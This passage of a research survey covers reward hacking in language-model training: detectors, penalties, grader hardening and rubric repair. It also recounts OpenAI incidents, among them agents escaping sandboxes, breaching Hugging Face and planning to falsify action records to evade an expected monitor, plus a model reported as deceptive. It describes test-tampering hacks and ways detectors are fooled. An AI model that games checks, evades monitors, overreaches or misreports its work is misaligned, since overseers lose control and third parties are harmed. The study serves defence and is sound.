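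The argument allows two remedies. One is to limit the agent's capability, for instance by keeping it near a base policy or stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, however few bits of information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation with which an agent does better than an uninformed one. As with finite lists of policies, the proof doesn't show which proxy to use.

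The other remedy is to keep learning what people want while the agent works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward while pursuing it may refuse to learn or may manipulate the learning, for example by steering it towards a reward that is easier to earn. Some corrections will also come only after the agent has acted.

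ReQueST avoids part of this problem by making its queries inside a world model before the agent is deployed. It also doesn't satisfy the theorem's second assumption, because its queries depend on the environment. The designer can concentrate on outcomes that are attainable in that environment instead of preparing for every possible one, so the factor 1/p no longer applies in the same way. How much this helps depends on how well the world model matches the deployment environment.

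## Experiments with reward-hacking detectors for language models

ReQueST needs a world model so that an agent can make its mistakes in simulation. A language model learning to write code usually doesn't need this protection because it works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes do little harm. A developer can therefore let the model hack its reward during training, study the hacks and correct them before deployment.

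This only works if the developer notices the hacks. A training run produces far more transcripts than people can read, so researchers have built safety classifiers that look for hacks automatically. Missed hacks can have effects beyond a few bad programs. In *RH-Detect* (2026), Quan, Opryshko and colleagues note a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic that a model which learned to hack realistic training tasks could also start cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage.

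### Passing the tests without solving the task

Developers often train language models on tasks that a program, called the grader, can check. In a coding task, the model earns a reward if its code passes the grader's tests. Passing these tests is the proxy for solving the problem.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a simple task with such a gap. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both the solution file and the test file. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 50, the model can write 3 × 5 + 7, change the target in the solution file to 22 and pass the test. It can also delete the check from the test file.

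Hacks of real software can be harder to spot. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch that looked up which function had called it and behaved differently inside two of the tests. Another patch detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), can spread a hack quickly. The model writes several answers to each task, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage. Suppose a passing answer earns 1.2 and a failing one 0.2, and one answer out of eight is a hack that passes while the other seven fail. The average is 0.325, so the hack has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If seven of the eight were hacks that passed, each would have an advantage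 of only 0.125. Training reinforces a hack most strongly when it is rare and the task is too hard for the model to solve without hacking.

### What a detector can read

A detector can read the finished answer, including any commands the model ran. This shows what the model did, but an answer copied from a leaked solution may look the same as one the model worked out itself.

Many models also write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning sometimes includes an explicit plan to cheat, which is easy to detect. But it can also contain a plausible derivation of an answer that the model actually took from a hint.

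A detector with access to the model's internals can use activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes each word. It can also use gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Both might reveal a hack that the text conceals, but an outside auditor who can only send the model questions can't obtain either.

### Six models as detectors

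Quan and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models can detect reward hacks without special training. They combined eleven public datasets in a single format and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Each model read a task and a response, then estimated the probability that the response was a hack.

| Source | Transcripts | Share of hacks | Basis of the labels |
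|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 52% | Language-model judge |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 51% | How the response was produced, with no further check |
| TRACE | 517 | 52% | People |
| MALT | 419 | 46% | People |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 50% | A fixed rule |
| Matonski | 100 | 50% | Language-model judge |

TRACE and MALT contain long transcripts in which an agent uses tools over many steps. Results on them differed sharply from results on the other sources, which are mostly short. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored an AUROC of 0.960 but became unavailable before the MALT test.

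| Detector | AUROC, all sources | False alarms | Accuracy, TRACE and MALT | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The share of hacks that the four strongest detectors caught was also 25 to 28 percentage points lower in TRACE and MALT. These two sources most resemble a deployed coding agent's work, so they are probably the better guide to how detectors would perform in practice. They are also the only two with human labels. The share may be lower because long transcripts are harder to judge, or because language models agree more readily with labels from other models or simple rules. Quan and colleagues caution that the comparison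 can't separate these explanations, because length, task type and labelling all change together.

Removing the monitored model's written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a small detector, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller test set. With only the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash fell to 0.645. The reasoning somewhat helped the more capable detector, but most of the evidence was in the monitored model's visible behaviour.

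Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B as a detector on five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. It rose by 0.239 on Jozdien but fell by 0.140 on School of Reward Hacks. Training also made the detector much more confident in some of its wrong answers. When a detector trained on written responses judged multiple-choice answers instead, its AUROC dropped from 0.997 to 0.445, slightly worse than guessing. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector trained on known hacks will recognise a new kind.

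### How many alarms are real

About half of the transcripts in these tests contain reward hacks. Hacks may be much rarer in a real training run, in which case a higher proportion of a detector's alarms would be false, even if its error rates stayed the same.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of runs that contain reward hacking and 5% of runs that don't. If 1% of 10,000 runs contain reward hacking, the detector flags 90 of those 100 runs and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

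| Share of runs that are hacks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it compares one hack with one honest run, regardless of how common each is. If 1% of runs are hacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. The lowest false-alarm rate in the benchmark, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was more than twice that.

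The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged runs. Discarding 585 of 10,000 runs wastes little data. Subtracting reward from all 585 penalizes 495 honest solutions along with the 90 hacks, and if those honest solutions have something in common, the model learns to avoid it. In both cases, the ten hacks that the detector missed keep their full reward.

### A small detector that relies on reasoning

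Running a large language model on every transcript is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a network with 14 million parameters on a laptop for 15 hours. They estimate very roughly that running it costs a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as a judgement by GPT-5.4.

Belenky and colleagues took their data from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of transcripts of agents working in a command line. Researchers had instructed some of the agents to cheat, and a model had then rewritten those agents' messages to remove references to the instruction. Belenky and colleagues deleted a third of the rewritten transcripts because traces of the instruction remained. No task appeared in both the training and test sets, and about a third of the 690 test transcripts were hacks.

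| Detector | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same network, reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| Network trained without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |
| Large language models, reasoning removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The last row comes from Terminal-Wrench, which used a larger set of transcripts. On a matched set of 442 full transcripts, the small network caught 91% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and GPT-5.4 caught 71%.

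One possible cause of the drop without reasoning is that the network had learned to recognise reasoning about cheating. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the model that had rewritten every hack in the test set and none of the honest runs, which would not help it detect hacks in deployment. The large models had no training on these transcripts and lost much less when the reasoning was removed, which suggests that the commands alone contain evidence that the small network failed to use.

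Belenky and colleagues found that their network was easy to fool. When a language model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected hacks and left the commands unchanged, the network missed seven of them. In a short artificial sequence, replacing one token (a word or part of a word) raised the predicted probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877.

### Signals inside the model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a detector that can raise an alarm before the model has finished its answer. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small language models, one on ordinary instructions and one on the School of Reward Hacks dataset. They passed each version's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that are mostly zero, and trained a simple classifier on these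 features to tell the two versions apart. The detector averages the classifier's probability over the words of an answer and over the model's last four layers, and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

The training labels therefore indicated which version of the model had produced an answer, even if that answer was honest. For testing, Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-4o label each answer based on its content. They also tested new versions of each model, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The lowest score came from a Llama model trained with 5% hacking examples, the mixture closest to accidental contamination.

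As in Pan and colleagues' detection task, a detector that flags everything can earn a high F1 score when most cases are hacks. The average alarm probability is more informative. It rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, so a developer might use it to notice that a new batch of data has changed a model, even if the verdicts on single answers are unreliable.

The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a filter that reads only the first few sentences would work better on Llama than on Qwen.

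Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, looked for hacks that leave no trace in the text. In their maths task, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so the model can copy it and write a plausible derivation. To check whether a response was copied, the researchers replaced the problem number with a wrong answer and ran the model again. If the model then got the problem wrong, they labelled the original response a hack. Because the label depends on how the model answers after the number changes, a persuasive explanation doesn't affect it.

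Their method, GRIFT, works in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient for each response, using small sets of added weights in five of the model's layers.
2. It compresses the gradient to a short list of numbers of fixed length, the fingerprint.
3. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. A reviewer reads 16 typical responses from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

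A strong language model stood in for the reviewer. If d_h is a response's squared distance from the centre of the hacking cluster, and d_n its squared distance from the centre of the other, the score is

S = exp(−d_h) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_n))

A response with d_h = 0.5 and d_n = 1.5 scores 0.73, and one halfway between the centres scores 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT at several points in training, while hacking was spreading. On coding problems, its F1 score was about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning and about 60% for a method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model has its answer. The three methods ranked in the same order on multiple-choice logic problems, where a model can earn reward by guessing. GPT-5 supplied the labels there by judging whether the reasoning supported the answer, so that result is weaker evidence about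 hidden hacks.

GRIFT performed worse once hacks made up more than 90% of responses, because its clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The same problem should arise when hacks are very rare. With 1% hacks, the algorithm may split the honest responses between both groups, and a reviewer who reads 16 responses from each group may see no hacks.

### Fewer alarms or fewer hacks

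Developers can use a reward-hacking detector during training, either to filter the responses the model learns from or to lower the reward for flagged responses. The number of flagged hacks may then fall because the model hacks less, or because it hacks in ways the detector misses. Training against a detector can make it less reliable, since undetected hacks still receive full reward.

Only a check that plays no part in training can distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders of medical and scientific answers, using a panel of other models as the independent check. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgements. When it supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B,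 had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and the scores it gave stayed close to the panel's throughout training.

Even with the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of what the grader had newly accepted during training. That share didn't grow, so the model was probably benefiting from the grader's ordinary mistakes without learning to cause more of them. The panel and the graders were all language models, so an error they shared would not show up in either score.

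### Filtering flagged responses

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking had taken over and had the model answer the training problems again. They then trained it to imitate the answers that had correct results and that GRIFT didn't flag. The table shows the model's accuracy when it couldn't benefit from the leaked answer, which they measured with the same swap test they used for labelling.

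| Training | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the hackable task | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early, no further training | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Imitation of randomly chosen answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Imitation of answers chosen by the truncation method | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Imitation of answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |

GRIFT's filtering does not use the swap test, so the gain reflects more than GRIFT flagging fewer answers. The fairest comparison is with randomly chosen answers, where the training method is the same, and there GRIFT added 5.1 points in maths and 7.4 in code. In maths, most of the improvement over the first row came from stopping early, which a developer can do without a good detector, but only after noticing that hacking has begun.

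About 88% of the maths answers that GRIFT kept passed the swap test, so roughly one in eight was still a hack. Accuracy also stayed well below that of the model trained without leaks. If a developer can find the leak, removing it works better than filtering out the hacks it causes.

Filtering training examples before reinforcement learning can also help. In *Countdown-Code*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters first learned from example solutions, some of which contained hacks. Removing those examples kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, because the model hadn't already learned to hack and there was little hacking to reinforce.

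Filtering during reinforcement learning was less reliable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used a perfect detector with access to the correct labels to discard every response that earned its reward by overwriting the tests. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

This happened partly because some of the remaining responses solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. The detector kept them because their solutions were correct, and training then reinforced everything in them, including the overwriting. The filter also did not discourage successful hacks, because discarded responses have no effect on training. A detector for this purpose needs to flag attempted hacks as well as successful ones, and to lower the reward for both.

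### Penalising flagged responses

*Countdown-Code* also tested a fixed penalty for each detected hack. The hacking rate fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept rising during training. The paper compared this with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to hack in general. Inoculation also brought hacking below 20% but preserved less of the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

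Raising the penalty also reduced the hacking rate on coding tasks not used in training, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. This is better evidence than a falling rate on the training puzzles, because learning to evade one check would not explain less hacking on other tasks. But the experiment depended on reliable information about which answers were hacks, and most detectors don't provide that.

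Reliable checks are usually slow, so a developer may be able to run them on only some responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which responses to check and how much to penalise a hack. If a passing response receives reward *a* and an ordinary failure receives *b*, they propose giving a hack 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. The table shows the effect on the earlier group of eight, with one hack and seven failures.

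| Treatment of the hack | Its reward | Its advantage | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 1.2 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Caught and scored as a failure | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught and given 2b − a | −0.8 | −0.875 | +0.125 |

Scoring the hack as a failure teaches the model nothing here because all eight rewards are then equal. The larger penalty exactly reverses what the model would have learned.

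Li and colleagues check groups with few passing answers first, because unchecked hacks have the largest advantage there. They started from a model that hacked in 24% of its answers to LeetCode problems and checked up to a third of the passing answers at each step. Hacking fell nearly to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers were hacks by the end. The random checks also used about twice as many labels, because the number of passing answers stayed high.

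Another scheme checked passing answers at random and enlarged the penalty to make up for those it hadn't checked. In the Countdown puzzles, a caught hack received −5.94 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted checks. A very large penalty on one answer also raises the advantage of every other answer in its group, including unchecked hacks.

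The method offers a developer some advance warning. Li and colleagues took a fixed set of answers from the start of each run and calculated the average advantage that hacks would have under a given checking scheme:

J = Σ (1/K) Σ Aᵢ

The outer sum covers the groups, K is the number of answers in a group, and the inner sum adds the advantages Aᵢ of the hacks in each group. A negative J means training should make hacks less likely. The sign of J correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs. The size of J was less useful, since a scheme with a better J sometimes trained worse.

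Li and colleagues used the same reliable check to set the penalties and to count the remaining hacks. This matters little for the Countdown puzzles, because the check compares the arithmetic directly with the original numbers and target. For LeetCode, the check is the problem's full test suite, so a wrong program that passed it would count as a success in both training and measurement.

### Auditing the grader before training

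A developer could also find and fix holes in the grader before training starts, so that hacks exploiting them earn no reward and no detector has to catch them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for these holes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. For example, submitting code that prints the answer without computing it would expose a grader that accepts printed text as proof of a correct answer.

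Rajan used language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests and known correct fixes. The models tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each patch that passed alongside the correct fix and compared their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22% of tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 58%. An audit that finds no such patch therefore shows only that one particular attacker failed, and a model that becomes stronger during training may succeed.

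Comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the correct fix was essential. When Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown part of the correct fix, it often solved the bug by accident, and 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. A real difference in behaviour may still be harmless. Only 22% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that differed from the correct fix in a case the bug report described.

Rajan applied the same comparison to data that developers had already used for training. Of 873 solutions that had passed their tests, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix in a case the bug report described. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second model agreed on nearly all of those and judged others wrong too, so at least one of the two models judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked either review. If 6.9% is right, about 57% of the alarms raised on this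 data by the detector in the base-rate example would be correct.

Repairs were harder to trust than attacks. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, and 62% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. Another model, acting as judge, reported that seven tasks were repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. A developer who relied on the judge would have started training with known exploits still working in six tasks, and might also have penalized correct solutions.

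Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the whole cycle and built such checks into it. They first move the grader to a separate sandbox, so that the agent can't edit it. Then they repeat three steps:

1. One model, which can read the grader's code, tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. Another model examines the successful attack and changes the grader to block it.
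3. The system keeps the change only if a reviewing model finds that it doesn't weaken the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task.

Zeng and colleagues used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then attacked the tasks with stronger models. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Attempt | Original grader | Separate sandbox only | After all repairs |
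|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs blocked most attacks with almost no effect on honest work. Repeating the cycle also helped. When Zeng and colleagues collected attacks on the original separated grader and repaired it only once, with the same protection for honest solutions, 83.3% of the attacks made with access to the code still succeeded.

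An attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded in most attempts. A model in training normally can't read the code, but it can learn about the grader by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues attacked each task three times, so a hack that works in 5% of attempts would go undetected 86% of the time. A GRPO group of 16 answers would include a successful use of that hack more often than not, and if that were the only passing answer, it would get the strongest possible reinforcement. However, Zeng and colleagues instructed their attackers to cheat, and a model in training may seldom try to.

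These audits measured how easily a grader accepts wrong work, not how much a model would hack after training against that grader. Rajan makes no claim about training, and cites an experiment on simple Python problems in which leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does report a training result. An agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code until the language model grading them accepted wrong answers. After the hack appeared, the researchers added a check on the style of the answers, and the hack did not return in later runs.

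### Rubrics that the model repairs itself

Some tasks have no tests, only a written rubric that describes a good answer. In *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), a language model looks for flaws in its own rubric. It answers a task under the original rubric and writes a critique explaining why the answer is good by those rules. It then uses the task, answer and critique to rewrite the rubric, and answers again under the new version. The model's weights don't change.

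Gallego tested this on creative writing by adding a trap to each rubric, a piece of code that would give the maximum score to any text containing a certain word. A response counted as a hack if it contained that word. Each model attempted 48 tasks.

| Model | Original rubric | Told not to hack | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
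| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

Revising the rubric worked far better than telling the model not to hack. When another model scored the texts against the rubric without the trap, their quality scores stayed the same or improved. The fall in this hack is well established, because the count of trap words doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

Gallego also tested two coding agents whose instructions included the false claim that a benchmark rewarded ending every text with a question. The agents complied in 63% and 75% of cases at first, and in none after revising their instructions. But each agent was tested on only eight tasks, so one that still complied 30% of the time would have about a 6% chance of not complying in any of them.

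The correction can take effect before deployment, because a developer can run the procedure once for each type of task, check the new rubric and reuse it. The procedure needs a first answer that exploits the flaw, but this is harmless when the answer is only a film review with an odd word in it.

The planted flaws were unusually easy to find. A line of code that rewards one arbitrary word has nothing to do with good writing, and a model that rereads the rubric can delete it. It is also debatable whether using a word that the instructions promise to reward is hacking or obedience. Most misspecified rewards look reasonable. A rubric that rewards a cleaning robot for a room with no visible dirt contains no suspicious line, and a model's critique could praise the tidy room without mentioning that the robot had swept the dirt under the rug.

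## Observations of training runs and released systems

Gallego planted the flaw in each rubric and so knew what to look for. Developers of real systems don't know where the flaws in their rewards are, and sometimes they learn of one only after it has affected people. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published detailed accounts of two such failures. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a model because of what it found in its own tests.

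### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

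The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In Pan and colleagues' classification, this would be a reward that includes roughly the right objectives but weights them incorrectly.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74, so testing either signal alone would reveal no problem. If both are added with 20% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

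OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. A misspecified reward is therefore the likely but unproven cause. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects outside reactions, including a warning from Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

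The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the model had been trained to earn them, so it would have done well whether or not its answers were any better for people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results.

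OpenAI does not mention a learned classifier in its account of how it found the fault. The correction also came after the model had affected real users, arguably from the trial onward, since users in the trial were already reading its advice. Restoring the old version removed the behaviour but did not fix the reward. OpenAI promised to test later releases for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

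### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and ran in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. They escaped the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

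OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It records several earlier warnings, which Axios also covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know the significance of the messages in early July |
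| 27 June | A security monitor detected suspicious scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and agents turned out to have taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter access and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious internal activity, which OpenAI linked to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

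Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without OpenAI's help. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of this, so every correction OpenAI made was "before deployment" in the sense of before release. The important corrections still came too late to protect Hugging Face. The first outside effects came even earlier, on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research run used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site.

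### What the agents were after

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had little need for solutions because, within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret value that counts as proof of success on each task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a language model to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had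 obtained the value in the wrong way.

OpenAI hadn't actually included that check. The agents could have submitted the values and passed.

A safety classifier played a part in this incident, although it existed only in the agents' reasoning. The agents expected one but still looked for ways to cheat by swapping the target for an easier one, tampering with the grading or falsifying the record of their actions. At least 20% of the transcripts show a clear interest in altering the record, and about 7% contain small tests in which the recorded action differed from the real one. Most of the agents involved had tasks that seem to have been impossible to pass honestly. An agent with a solvable task might react to a classifier quite differently.

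The 7% figure also comes from a learned classifier and is probably too low. Wijk and colleagues had more transcripts than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search them. The model missed several cases of tampering, including some by the agent that had started the main message board.

### Whether the reward was at fault

An evaluation doesn't normally change a model's weights. If a misspecified reward contributed to the attack, it must have done so earlier, in training.

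OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found tasks that had rewarded this kind of conduct. One agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not see. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the program and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, using an interface that couldn't set the time. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time stamp and was also rewarded. In both cases the reward depended only on the result, not the method. OpenAI also found that the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose during one of the runs that produced the research model.

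OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that agents improvised messages to each other because this habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. This resembles goal misgeneralization, because rewarding cooperation was correct where the tool was available. But training then reinforced the improvised messages too. Their overall rate stayed about the same over the run, while the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents should have kept to themselves, rose sharply.

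The strongest evidence about the cause comes from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. This is the closest the incident comes to a controlled comparison, because the same models were working on both kinds of task in the same week. However, it can't separate impossibility from difficulty, and agents also joined in more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

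Broken tasks are also dangerous in training, because GRPO reinforces a rare hack most strongly when honest answers fail, as they always do on these tasks. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but can't ensure that every task is solvable at the scale of its runs.

How much the training rewards contributed is still uncertain. A rising rate of probing fits the idea that the rewards taught it, but a model might also probe more simply because it is getting more capable, and OpenAI reports no run in which it removed only those rewards. Experiments by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic do support the idea that hacks learned in training can lead to worse conduct. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent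 root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's fixes address the cause.

### Detectors that were switched off

OpenAI's released products have classifiers that block dangerous requests about computer security. OpenAI turned them off for the ExploitGym test because they would have kept it from measuring what the model could do. That left the sandbox as the main protection.

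In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI tested auto-review, a second model that checks risky steps in its coding product before they happen, on some of the recorded actions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning along with their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

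These tests used an attack that OpenAI already understood, and the company gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary runs, where hacks may be rare. The alarm of 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the break-in, but the responders found its source and still let the run continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule might have made more difference than a better classifier.

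Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September that tested the new arrangements within a month. An agent in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had discovered suspicious activity eleven days after the agents first contacted the internet. The response was much faster this time, but it still came after the agent had reached an outside system, and it took longer than the half hour OpenAI had set for ruling out a false alarm.

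OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company resumed training in October with stronger safeguards and no internet access. Removing internet access prevents one kind of harm whether or not the agent still tends to cheat.

As a separate part of its plan, OpenAI is changing what the agent learns by extending its use of models it calls alignment reward models, which identify unsafe behaviour during training and discourage it. These are safety classifiers used as penalties, so a model can learn to get around them. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning. If it keeps to that, a monitor that reads the reasoning can still be a partly independent check on whether the penalties are working.

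### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Most of the public detail comes from one *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the *Journal* did not identify the evaluations.

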